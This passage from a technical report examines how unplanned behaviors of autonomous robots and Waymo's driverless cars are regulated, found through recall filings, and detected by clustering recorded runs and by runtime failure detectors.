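The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023 but not yet fully applicable, comes closer to addressing the problem. For autonomous machines with "self-evolving" behavior, it requires controls that keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. It also requires these machines to record data about safety-related decisions, which must remain available for a year, but this is not a requirement to report the data. Lawyers could also dispute whether a policy that stops learning before delivery counts as self-evolving.

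The public AI Incident Database collects accounts of harm from AI systems, including some robots, mostly from news stories. It is useful for comparing accidents across companies but less suited to finding early signs of trouble, because newspapers are unlikely to report harmless, unplanned behavior, such as a robot wiping a counter halfway through unloading the dishwasher.

### Privacy, storage and reasons not to look

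More recording means more video of people who may not want to be filmed. California requires makers of automated cars to disclose what personal information they collect beyond what the car needs to operate safely, or to anonymize that information. If they sell or lease the car, they need written approval to collect such information in identifiable form, and the California DMV does not let them deny use of the car to someone who refuses. But the state's definition of personal information covers only owners, lessees and passengers, so it leaves out pedestrians whom the car's cameras film.

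The problem is worse in a home, where a robot's cameras may record children, medicines and bank letters. A developer can blur faces, delete clips after review, or process the video on the robot and send back only a description of its movements. Each of these measures makes some surprises harder to understand. For example, a record of the arm's path would not show what the robot had picked up.

Storage limits how much full sensor data a developer can keep. If a car's sensors produced 1 gigabyte a second, 20 hours of driving a day would fill 72 terabytes, and 1,000 such cars would produce 72 petabytes a day. But a developer doesn't need to keep everything at full quality. A policy embedding of 4,096 numbers, saved ten times a second at two bytes per number, takes about 6 gigabytes over the same 20 hours, less than a ten-thousandth as much. If the embeddings were saved with the car's actions,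 a developer could search for similar situations long after the images were deleted. The main drawback is that a retrained policy produces different numbers for the same scene, so the search works only within one version of the policy.

A harder problem is that companies have an incentive not to search their logs, because a search may reveal a defect that they must then report and perhaps correct through a recall. If they never search, they can truthfully say they knew of no problem. NHTSA's rules weaken this incentive for crashes, because a company has "notice" of a crash as soon as it receives an allegation from any source, including an unverified news story or lawsuit. Fines for failing to report can reach $27,874 per violation per day. But the order contains no similar penalty for failing to look for strange behavior that has not yet caused a crash.

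Companies have some selfish reasons to search for unplanned behaviors. Fixing a behavior quietly in testing costs less than recalling a fleet, and passengers may find it anyway and record it on their phones. Regulators could strengthen these incentives by being more lenient with companies that disclose problems early. Similarly, pilots in the US who promptly send NASA confidential reports of unintentional violations can usually avoid a penalty. Some commenters on the crash order suggested independent verification instead, but NHTSA declined, partly because verification would delay the reports.

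### Why the counts are hard to compare

A rise in reports may mean only that a fleet is driving more. If a company has 50 reportable crashes in 10 million miles one year and 80 in 20 million the next, its total rises by 60% while its rate falls from 5 to 4 per million miles. NHTSA doesn't collect mileage through the order and says the program isn't designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. California collects mileage, so readers can calculate rates from its figures.

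Changes in reporting rules can also alter the number of crash reports, even if driving stays the same. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that the previous federal order covered every crash of an automated car. That order often produced several reports of the same crash. Since June 2025, companies no longer have to report some minor crashes in which another vehicle hit the automated car, and usually only one company reports each crash, so the number of reports could fall. For driver assistance, the new order dropped crashes that qualified only because a vehicle needed towing. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticizes this change and argues that regulators should strengthen the program instead.

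The new order also ended the monthly reports in which companies confirmed they had nothing to report. Now, if a company sends nothing, an outsider can't tell whether it had no crashes or failed to report them. California still requires companies to state when no reportable event has occurred.

Pooling software versions can hide a behavior that only one of them has. Suppose a company releases a new version every month, each version drives 2 million miles, and only one of them enters closed lanes, 12 times in all. The rate for that version is 6 per million miles, but the rate for the year is 0.5. Outside researchers looking for unplanned behavior in federal crash reports would need the name of the automation version and the written account of each crash. NHTSA lets companies request confidentiality for both, so researchers may be unable to separate the versions.

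California's braking reports cover only roads with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or more, so a test fleet that moves from side streets to faster roads will probably report more hard braking even if its software hasn't changed. The monthly reports also stop when the fleet moves from testing into regular service and begins to carry paying passengers.

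## What Waymo's recall filings show about behaviors found on the road

Manufacturers report safety defects to NHTSA in a "Part 573" report, which describes the defect, the events that led to the recall and the remedy. Five of the reports that Waymo filed between December 2025 and November 2026 concern things its driverless taxis did on public roads. No car has to go back to a workshop in these recalls, because Waymo owns the whole fleet and can update the software itself or restrict where the cars drive.

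| Behavior | Filed | Vehicles | Driving systems affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses (25E084) | December 10, 2025 | 3,067 | Fifth generation, from the August 20, 2025 release until the November 5 release |
| Entering floodwater (26E026) | May 6, 2026 | 3,791 | Fifth and sixth generation, before operating changes on April 20, 2026 |
| Entering freeway construction zones (26E035) | June 17, 2026 | 3,871 | Fifth generation, if capable of driverless freeway trips |
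| Entering closed freeway lanes (26E086) | November 19, 2026 | 4,488 | Fifth and sixth generation |
| Mishandling intersections that police direct by hand | November 19, 2026 | 4,488 | Fifth and sixth generation |

A recall includes every car with the affected software, so the vehicle counts reflect the size of the fleet rather than how often the behavior occurred. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists 1,212 vehicles for Waymo's May 2025 recall. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives 4,488 for each November recall. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* notes an early press report of 3,871, but that is the June recall's figure, so the reporter may have taken it from the wrong filing.

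### Driving past stopped school buses

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out, and wait until the signals end. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then drove on while the stop arm was still out. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo says it identified this event through "field monitoring" and later determined that it was the first known case. The company doesn't explain what the monitoring consists of, but it must include more than a check for crashes and citations, because this event involved neither. In October, engineers investigated a rise in how often cars were passing stopped buses, and found the cause.

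Waymo had already designed its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including city buses and school buses, when it released new software on August 20. The release, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. With the new predictions, a car yielding to a school bus sometimes wrongly calculated that it was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the way.

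This is the clearest compositional behavior in the series. Stopping for a school bus is right, and so is moving aside for a bus that needs to get through, but a car that does both in front of an extended stop arm may drive past children. Waymo doesn't describe its training data or say which parts of the system are learned, so an outsider can't check whether each act is close to a demonstration. Both acts were already established parts of the car's behavior, which is the best available substitute for that check. The case also fits ISO's "multiple-point functional insufficiency", since the older feature caused no known trouble until the predictions changed.

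Separate tests of the two components might have found nothing wrong with either. Running the August release and its predecessor through the same simulated school-bus scenes would have been more likely to catch the problem. Lee and colleagues used this kind of side-by-side simulation to compare two collision-avoidance systems for aircraft.

Waymo's engineers made staying stopped for a school bus a higher priority than clearing the way. The company began sending out the change on November 5, outside its normal release schedule, and every affected car had it by November 17, eight weeks after the first known event. Waymo knows of 12 citations for the behavior and no collisions.

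People outside the company noticed at about the same time. According to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*, an Atlanta television station aired video in September of a Waymo driving around a school bus. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a car that approached from a side street, stopped, and then steered around the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off. This happened on September 22, the same day as Waymo's first known event, but the car in that event slowed and went on, so there may have been two events that day. Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, the investigators thought other such incidents were likely, and they were right. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the Austin school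 district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's public schools recorded six.

Some school buses carry cameras that record every vehicle that passes an extended stop arm, so school districts can detect this behavior more easily. Few other unplanned behaviors have a dedicated detector.

### School buses after the fix

Waymo's cars kept passing school buses after November 17, sometimes for other reasons. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, describes one case in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the stop arms. This behavior wasn't unplanned under the working definition, because a person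 had in effect told the car to go, although it would have looked the same to a child at the curb as the September incident.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query" to find out whether the fix was adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo completed the fix. The fix may still have reduced how often incidents happened. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks, and about 50 weeks passed between the completed fix and the query. If there were 40 incidents in the nine weeks and 60 in the next 50, most would have come after the fix even though the weekly rate had fallen by nearly three quarters. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that the real total is hidden, so the numbers in this example are invented. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

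### Slowing for floodwater without stopping

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. Waymo doesn't say how its staff learned of this, but the same day they restricted service at times and places where floods on faster roads were likely. Four days later the company decided on a recall.

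The car detected the water, so the main fault was in its response. It is hard to say whether that response was compositional, because Waymo left the form's field for the cause of the defect blank. Waymo limits the defect to "higher speed roadways", which suggests that the cars do stop for deep water on slower ones. On a fast road, stopping in the lane risks a rear-end crash, and the software may have been balancing that risk against the danger of the water. That would be another conflict between two sensible behaviors. But the cars may instead have had only one response to water on fast roads, which was to slow down, even when the water was too deep to cross.

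The recall includes systems produced since March 2022, so a recent update probably didn't cause the problem, and comparing two recent releases might not have revealed it. The scene also wasn't hard to imagine, since Waymo had published a flooded street among the examples from its world model about two months earlier.

The problem continued after the restrictions. About two weeks after the recall, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas, according to SFist (2026). The original filing promised a final remedy but did not describe it, and NHTSA told the company to send an amended report with a description.

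### Driving between the cones

The freeway cases began in Phoenix on April 11, 2026, when a Waymo drove past signs for a closed ramp and into a planned construction zone. This happened five more times on April 19. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes how Waymo's internal safety committee began reviewing these events on April 20 and restricted freeway driving until the cars had better information about closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

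Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of those cars, told a television station that the car "started freaking out as we got closer to the merge" (The Washington Times, 2026). He said it then accelerated down the construction lane to 70 miles per hour, toward what he and his fiancée thought were trucks, and that nobody answered their call for help.

Waymo attributes the defect to "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards" and/or a failure to recognize the construction zone, which are very different faults. A car that drives up a closed ramp because it missed the signs is doing one ordinary thing in the wrong place because of a perception error. If a car steers between cones to avoid a hazard, it has combined obstacle avoidance with a lane change, both of which are sensible in other settings. The Phoenix entries look like perception errors, since Waymo says the cars did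 not recognize the signs. At least some of the Bay Area entries were probably compositional.

The evidence supports only "at least some" because Waymo describes what the seven cars did in one sentence, which doesn't identify the other hazards or say how many cars were avoiding one. NHTSA's first version of the report, from June 17, mentions only general software improvements and new operating procedures. In the amended version of July 2, Waymo says the update improves recognition of construction zones and also gives them more weight relative to other hazards. Engineers would have had little reason to change the weighting if every car had simply failed to detect the cones.

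The update also makes a car slow down when it detects that it may be in a construction zone, which addresses the second half of Slade's ride. Speeding up in an empty freeway lane is normally fine, and a coned-off lane is also empty, so a car that swerves into a coned-off lane may then accelerate.

Seven cars made the same mistake on one day. If they did so at the same site, the incidents are closer to one discovery than to seven, because cars with the same software will often respond to the same cones in the same way. This repetition makes the behavior easier to notice, but it also means a fleet can do something dangerous several times before anyone has reviewed the first recording.

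### More closed lanes, and a ban in California

Waymo began updating the cars on June 16 and resuming freeway trips on June 25. By October, its cars were entering closed lanes again. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) and Rivers report that recall 26E086 lists eight events between October 1 and November 6. Waymo released another update on November 6 to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days later, three cars drove into lanes marked with cones as closed for construction.

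The California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways from November 11. A DMV spokesperson called the operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering construction zones where people were working. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports two incidents behind the order. In one, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. In the other, a car appeared to try to get around a California Highway Patrol traffic break. Both happened after Waymo had taken measures in response to May 18.

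Press accounts disagree about whether the Burlingame entries happened before or after the update. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* gives November 5, the day before the update. But KQED wrote on November 17 that the incident happened the previous week, which fits the three entries that the recall documents date to November 9. If the Burlingame cars were the three in the recall documents, as seems likely, the update failed within three days.

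In a traffic break, a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, usually so that someone can clear the road ahead. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, notes that even drivers who have never seen one tend to stay behind the police car. The Waymo tried to pass and, according to Rivers, briefly drove onto the shoulder. Overtaking a slow vehicle through open space is an ordinary maneuver, so the car may have applied a familiar action in a new situation. It may also have failed to recognize the patrol car as an emergency vehicle, and we can't tell which from a video taken outside the car.

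The published descriptions of the closed-lane recall don't settle the cause either. Wilkins quotes the fault as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid closed lane[s]", which could describe a car that misreads the cones or one that reads them correctly but gives something else higher priority. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo refers only to "unusual circumstances". If the June update had fully corrected the priorities, the autumn entries would suggest a recognition fault, but nobody outside the company can tell whether it did.

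As a temporary remedy, Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips nationwide in November, for the second time in 2026. It had offered them in five of its areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Stopping these trips protects road workers immediately by keeping driverless cars out of the situations where the behavior appeared, but the behavior remains in the software. The restriction also cuts off most of the recordings that could reveal other versions of the behavior. Waymo still tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, according to Potter, but a careful specialist will often take over before the car finishes doing something strange.

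### An officer who disappears from view

The other November recall followed a collision, the only one that accounts of these five recalls link to the recalled behavior. A Waymo had followed a police officer's directions at an intersection, and then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the fault as failing to stay stopped for police hand signals, so the car presumably started moving once it could no longer see the officer.

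If that is what happened, the behavior is compositional. A car should obey an officer who holds up a hand, and it should go back to following the traffic lights when nobody is directing traffic. Doing one after the other is dangerous when a passing truck hides an officer who is still there. A test that ends once the car stops for an officer would never cover its return to following the lights. Waymo finished the software update on November 6, almost two weeks before it filed the recall, and there is no recurrence in the November accounts.

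### What many cars do together

Some odd behavior appears only when many copies of the same software operate in the same place. In 2024, news outlets reported that Waymo cars in a San Francisco parking lot were honking at one another. In 2026, empty Waymos gathered in an Atlanta neighborhood, and Wilkins lists cars "swarming suburbs en masse" among the company's recent troubles. Neither case is part of the five recalls, but neighbors can object to such behavior even if it endangers no one.

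Sensible rules could produce both behaviors. Suppose a car honks whenever another vehicle backs toward it. This prevents minor collisions on an ordinary street, but in a lot where dozens of cars with the same rule are parking, a single maneuver may set off several horns. Similarly, if every idle car looks for a quiet street near its next likely passenger, and they all choose the same one, that street will fill with cars.

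A search that runs one copy of the policy at a time can't find these effects, however many scenes it tries, because the other cars in the simulation normally behave like human drivers. To find them, a developer would have to fill a simulated lot or neighborhood with copies of the policy. The working definition would also need to change slightly, since each car is doing something familiar and the combination is new only at the level of the group.

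### A low crash rate and recurring odd behavior

Waymo calls the November recalls "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach" and part of refining its technology as it moves into more complicated settings. Potter reports that the company also called the freeway episodes "largely isolated incidents" and has pointed to its crash record in earlier disputes. By Waymo's analysis, its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer serious crashes than comparable human drivers. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that the 82% figure comes from more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026.

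These figures are compatible with the recalls, mainly because a car that enters a closed lane and leaves without hitting anything does not count as an injury crash. The filings and press accounts list 24 entries into closed freeway lanes or construction zones between April and November. Even if each entry had a 5% chance of injuring someone, which would be a high risk, the expected number of injury crashes would be 1.2. If human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over the same miles, an 82% reduction would leave 180, and one more crash would change the reduction to 81.9%.

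An average over all miles also hides poor performance in rare situations. If a fleet met 100 stopped school buses in a million miles and illegally passed five, where human drivers would pass one, it would be five times worse than people at this task. It could still have far fewer injury crashes overall, since almost all crashes happen in other situations. The relevant rate for parents at a bus stop is the number of illegal passes per stopped bus rather than per mile.

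It is unclear whether Waymo's cars are worse than human drivers around school buses. Waymo's safety board looked at how often people pass school buses illegally before deciding on the recall, but the filing doesn't include the comparison. Of the six vehicles that passed the bus in Austin on January 12, five were ordinary passenger cars, and the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. However, the human drivers' mistakes were at least partly independent of one another, whereas the September software gave thousands of cars the same tendency at once. The next software change could introduce another tendency in the same way.

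It is also unclear how reassuring the lack of injuries should be. Waymo argues in the school-bus filing that its cars could still detect and avoid people while driving past a bus. That is plausible, and the crash record broadly supports it. But the absence of injuries in the 11 closed-lane entries that autumn is weak evidence by itself. Even if each entry had carried a 20% chance of injuring someone, there would have been about a 9% chance of no injuries in all 11.

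## Grouping recorded behavior and detecting new kinds

Once Waymo's engineers knew that their cars were passing stopped school buses, they could count how often it happened. Developers would like similar counts for behavior that nobody has identified yet. They can have a computer sort recorded behavior into groups, so that people can watch a few examples from each group instead of every run. They can also run a detector alongside the policy to raise an alarm when something looks unfamiliar or likely to fail.

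### From recordings to groups

*Behavior Graphs* (Bauer, Thumm and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete process for robots. It starts with rollouts that someone has labeled as successes or failures.

1. A program computes the policy embedding at every moment of every run.
2. It averages the embeddings over a short sliding window, because those from single moments are noisy.
3. It compresses each average to a few numbers, using a method (UMAP) that tries to keep similar windows close together.
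4. An algorithm called K-means places a fixed number of center points and assigns each window to the nearest one. The windows around each center form a group.
5. Consecutive windows from the same group become one segment, so a run turns into a short list such as "reach, grasp, place".
6. A vision-language model looks at sample images from each group and writes a caption, then checks the captions against one another.
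7. The program counts how often each group follows each other group.

These counts can be turned into shares. If the robot went directly from group $a$ to group $b$ a total of $n_{ab}$ times, that transition's share is

$$p_{ab}=\frac{n_{ab}}{\sum_{x} n_{ax}}$$

where the sum covers everything that ever came directly after $a$.

The result is a diagram with a circle for each group and an arrow for each transition. Clicking a circle or an arrow brings up videos of the runs that went through it.

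In a study of the diagram, 18 people examined 60 rollouts of each of three real-robot tasks and decided which demonstrations to collect next. Given a choice between the diagram and a video browser, 16 chose the diagram. Participants rated time pressure 40.3% lower and effort 37.6% lower with the diagram, but their decisions were about equally good with both tools. The diagram therefore saved work but didn't reveal problems that people had missed in the videos. The study was also about why robots fail, so it didn't test whether people would notice a robot doing something extra.

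There is separate evidence that the groups correspond to real stages of a task. Bauer and colleagues used the groups to estimate how far each run in 43 datasets had progressed. The correlation between the estimated and true order of moments was 22.9% higher than for the best competing method.

### An invented example: a towel on the stove

Suppose a robot can unload a plate, lay a towel on a cold stove, hang the towel up and turn on a burner. A developer has 100 recorded runs:

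| Order of actions | Runs |
|---|---|
| Unload plate, lay towel on stove, hang towel up | 50 |
| Unload plate, turn on burner | 49 |
| Unload plate, lay towel on stove, turn on burner | 1 |

Only the last run is dangerous. Suppose also that the wrist camera shows only the knob while the robot turns on the burner, so this segment looks the same in all 50 runs that contain it. Clustering the segments gives four groups: 100 segments of unloading, 51 of laying down the towel, 50 of hanging it up and 50 of turning on the burner. No group is small and no segment is far from its group's center, so a reviewer has no reason to look further.

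Counting transitions shows that after laying down the towel, the robot hung it up 50 times and turned on the burner once. The arrow from laying down the towel to turning on the burner has a share of 1/51, or about 2%, and clicking on it would bring up the dangerous run.

Clustering whole sequences can also work. A simple distance between two runs is the fewest added, removed or replaced actions needed to turn one into the other. The dangerous run is one change away from each of the common sequences, which are two changes away from each other. If the program groups only identical sequences, the dangerous run gets its own group. But if it joins any runs that are one change apart, the dangerous run links the two common kinds, and all 100 runs end up in one group.

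Checking only which action directly follows which can miss a new sequence of three or more actions. Suppose the usual runs are "lay towel, unload plate, hang towel" and "lay towel, hang towel, unload plate, turn on burner". A run of "lay towel, unload plate, turn on burner" then contains no new pair, even though the burner comes on while the towel is still on the stove. Bauer and colleagues propose a prefix tree instead. It starts a new branch wherever two runs diverge, so this run would have its own branch. The tree grows with the number of different orders, which is a problem for long tasks. If a robot never cleans a kitchen in the same order twice, every run ends on a new branch.

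The same process also works on demonstrations, so a developer could test the working definition directly by building the tree from demonstrations and tracing each rollout through it. If a rollout leaves the tree while all its segments belong to familiar groups, a compositional behavior may have begun at that point. The test depends on the tree including all the relevant demonstrations, and a large model's pretraining data is difficult to search.

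### What counts as similar

The groups depend on how the program represents behavior. Each common choice hides some differences and exaggerates others.

| Representation | May put together | May separate |
|---|---|---|
| Motion | Lifting a napkin and lifting a phone | Two harmless ways of folding a shirt |
| Policy embedding | Situations that the policy confuses | The same action in different light |
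| Written description | Clearing a table with and without an unrequested extra step | The same action in different words |

The policy embedding is a natural choice for finding crossings between tasks, and Zhao and colleagues used it to organize their archive of test scenes. Motion is easier to record and keeps the same meaning when a developer retrains the policy. Written descriptions are the easiest for people to check, but they omit anything the model that generated them failed to detect.

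Motion needs a distance that works for runs of different speeds. *Learning from the Test* (2026) uses dynamic time warping, which matches each moment of one run to a moment of the other and allows either run to pause. If $d(x_i,y_j)$ is the difference between moment $i$ of one run and moment $j$ of the other, the total distance builds up as

$$D(i,j)=d(x_i,y_j)+\min\{D(i-1,j),\ D(i,j-1),\ D(i-1,j-1)\}$$

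The program then merges the closest runs, then the closest groups, and stops at a chosen cutoff. In tests on simulated agents that had triggered bugs, a higher cutoff always gave fewer groups. One simulated walking robot still had hundreds of behavior patterns at the highest cutoff tested. The number of kinds of behavior a policy has therefore depends on the chosen cutoff.

The clustering algorithm also matters, because k-means assigns every window to a group, however odd the window is. DBSCAN and its relative HDBSCAN form groups where many windows lie close together and leave isolated ones unassigned, as "noise". *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (2026) uses HDBSCAN to find stages in robot tasks and trains a network to summarize what has happened so far in a run. Such a summary could help with the towel example, because turning on the burner would look different if the robot had recently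 laid a towel on the stove.

Driving researchers have worked on these problems for longer. *Extracting Traffic Primitives Directly from Naturalistically Logged Data for Self-Driving Applications* (2017) cuts driving logs into short recurring pieces and groups them in the same step, using a statistical model that doesn't need the number of groups in advance. *Toward Unsupervised Test Scenario Extraction for Automated Driving Systems* (2022) compares K-means, hierarchical clustering and DBSCAN on recordings of city intersections from two datasets, inD and Silicon Valley Intersections. The goal is to find scenarios experts could not have anticipated, but the paper scores each algorithm by how well its groups match an elaborate set of hand-written rules, so a perfect score would mean the clustering had found nothing the rules didn't already cover.

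Other projects use expert knowledge. *Traffic Scenario Clustering by Iterative Optimisation of Self-Supervised Networks* (2021) uses a few labeled scenarios to guide the grouping of unlabeled ones. *Expert-LaSTS* (Wurst, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2022) builds experts' ideas of similarity into the representation and reports better clustering and detection of new scenario types than the methods it was compared with. Groups made this way probably make more sense to engineers, but they may be worse at separating behavior that differs in a way no expert considered.

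### Grouping robot failures with language models

The best evidence on how well groups match human labels comes from grouping written descriptions of behavior. Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, tested their method on RoboFail, a dataset of 100 simulated and 30 real videos of failed kitchen tasks. Experts had already sorted these failures into eight kinds.

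The program first picks noticeably different frames from around the moment of failure. A vision-language model infers a likely cause from these frames and the robot's plan. A language model then groups the causes several times, using differently worded prompts, and merges the results into one set of categories. It then assigns each run to a category or flags it as an outlier.

The merged categories scored 0.958 out of 1 for agreement with the experts' categories. BERTopic, a standard program for grouping texts, scored 0.696, or 0.875 when a language model summarized its groups. A single grouping by Gupta and colleagues' method averaged 0.849, below BERTopic's higher score, so the method's lead comes from merging several groupings. When Gupta and colleagues' program assigned individual runs to categories, it scored 85.5% on a measure that penalizes both missed and mistaken assignments. Matching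 each explanation to the category with the most similar text embedding scored 32.4%.

These results are encouraging, but a language model scored how well the two sets of categories matched. The written causes were also less reliable than the categories. They agreed with the experts' explanations in 76% of simulated videos and 57% of real ones, again according to a language model. A developer should therefore watch some of the runs in a group before trusting its name.

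Gupta and colleagues also grouped 1,500 dashcam videos of crashes and near misses by human drivers. The groups included rear-end collisions, right-of-way violations at intersections and crashes in poor visibility, and closely resembled the US government's own list of crash types. For a robot navigating offices, the method found collisions with glass doors, featureless walls and thin protruding objects. The researchers then collected 40,000 more training samples in places where such failures were likely, which reduced the failure rate from 46% to 18%. Spreading the same number of samples evenly reduced it to 34%.

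Experts already knew many of these categories, which is a good reason to trust the method but weak evidence that it can find something nobody suspects. The method also starts from failed runs, so it would exclude a successful run in which a robot lifted paper off a bowl. A developer could apply it to successful runs by asking for unrequested actions instead of causes of failure.

### Categories written in advance

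*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Waymo's published collection of unusual driving, takes the opposite approach. It contains 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each, selected from the company's logs and sorted into 11 categories: construction, intersections, pedestrians, cyclists, multi-lane maneuvers, single-lane maneuvers, cut-ins, debris and animals, special vehicles, a hand-picked "spotlight" group, and others.

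To produce these categories, the team wrote rules instead of using a clustering algorithm. They applied the rules to labels that Waymo's software had already attached to the logs, such as the positions and paths of other road users. In one set of logs covering 6,391,012 miles, the rules selected 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%. Human reviewers then kept about 30% of that, which left 0.03% of the original driving. For the spotlight group, the team used Google's Gemini model to search for unusual objects, but someone still had to choose which objects to look for.

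The detailed criteria in the supplement to *WOD-E2E* include flooded roads, route changes caused by construction, and uniformed people directing traffic. All three situations later featured in Waymo's 2026 recalls, so the company had named them before its cars handled them badly. None of the published criteria mentions a school bus. The criteria describe what surrounds the car, so swerving into a closed lane and waiting behind the cones would both count as "construction". To find the swerve, someone would have to group what the cars did within each category.

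### Detectors that watch a run as it happens

Clustering works on finished recordings, while a runtime detector can stop a robot before it does damage. Most of these detectors calculate a score at each moment and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. The usual way to set the threshold is conformal prediction, which uses a set of successful runs to find

$$\delta_t=\mu_t+h_t$$

where $\mu_t$ is the average score at time $t$ and $h_t$ is a margin. The margin is wide enough that a new successful run stays below the threshold throughout with probability at least $1-\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.1$, at most about one successful run in ten should cause a false alarm. This guarantee applies only if the new runs resemble those used to set the threshold. RoboART's cutoff for edited photographs also comes from familiar examples.

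Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, describe Sentinel, which combines two detectors. One, called STAC, checks whether the policy keeps changing its mind. A robot that plans 50 steps and carries out 25 before planning again has two plans for the remaining 25. STAC compares them and adds up the differences over the run:

$$\eta_t=\sum_{i=0}^{j-1}\hat D\big(\bar\pi_{ik},\ \tilde\pi_{(i+1)k}\big)$$

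Here $k$ is the number of steps between plans, $j$ is the number of comparisons so far, $\bar\pi$ and $\tilde\pi$ are the older and newer plans for the same steps, and $\hat D$ measures how much they differ. STAC compares many sampled plans from each time instead of one, because a policy may have several good options at any moment. The second detector uses a vision-language model to judge from video of the run whether the robot is making progress.

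The table shows results for simulated robots closing boxes whose sizes differed from those in training.

| Detector | Failures detected | Successful runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| STAC | 99% | 7% |
| Vision-language model | 69% | 5% |
| Sentinel (both) | 100% | 10% |
| Distance from familiar embeddings | 100% | 100% |

The policy often failed at this task by moving erratically, which STAC is well suited to detect. When policies failed smoothly and confidently, for instance by putting an object in the wrong place, STAC detected only 44% of failures, while the combination detected 93%. A car that steers smoothly into a closed lane is more like this second kind of failure. On a real robot pushing a chair, Sentinel detected all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs.

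STAC might still help find compositional behavior, because a policy that switches from unloading to wiping has to abandon its previous plan. A single switch may not raise the total above the alarm threshold, but a developer could save the moments with the largest individual differences for review.

FAIL-Detect learns only from successes. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* that robots can fail in too many ways for anyone to collect examples of them all. Their most reliable score measures how improbable the robot's current observations are, compared with those from successful demonstrations. With the best score for each setting, they report a balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots, compared with 50% for guessing. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes not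 flagged.

False alarms rose sharply in unfamiliar conditions. In one task, where a robot had to fold a towel, Xu and colleagues crumpled the towel and put a spatula next to it. In another, they replaced a white or gray towel with a green one. With thresholds from ordinary runs, most of the scores led to alarms in most runs, including successful ones. The researchers suggest that some of these successes were so slow and jerky that they should perhaps count as failures. They may be right, but the false-alarm rate then depends heavily on what counts as success.

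*SAFE* (2025) describes a failure detector for VLAs that is meant to work on tasks it has never seen. The detector is a small network trained on policy embeddings from successful and failed runs. In one benchmark, the embeddings from failing runs clustered in the same "failure zone" whatever the task. The detector scored a failed run above a successful one about 78% of the time on new simulated tasks. On a real arm, the figure was 87% for familiar tasks but only 64% for new ones, and the embeddings from failing runs no longer formed a clear zone. False alarms exceeded the chosen limit in three of five benchmarks.

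For one VLA in simulation, SAFE predicted 40% of the failures after the first step. Such early alarms are useful for preventing damage, but they give little information about what the robot was going to do. The robot had barely moved, so the detector must have been responding to the scene or the task.

### Newer detectors

Several groups published successors in 2026. *FailureSpot* (2026) tries to identify when a failure begins, and *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines two detectors and raises an alarm if either one does. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) trained SAFE's detector and set its thresholds using additional runs with distracting objects and reworded instructions. This improved detection in changed conditions. For π0 on a real arm, the F1 score, which falls with both missed failures and false alarms, rose from 0.41 to 0.54, but raising an alarm on every run would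 have scored 0.73 because the robot failed so often.

The most relevant comparison is in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Its detector, VLA-TuG, learns from the part of each failed run before the failure. One simulated test held out every task that combined a particular skill, object and location, though each of these appeared in other tasks. The table gives the share of failures detected by the time they began, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. Random alarms would score at most 20%.

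| Detector | Familiar tasks | New combination of familiar parts | New skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-TuG | 67.0% | 47.0% | 39.0% |
| SAFE (with memory of the run) | 64.7% | 41.2% | 30.1% |
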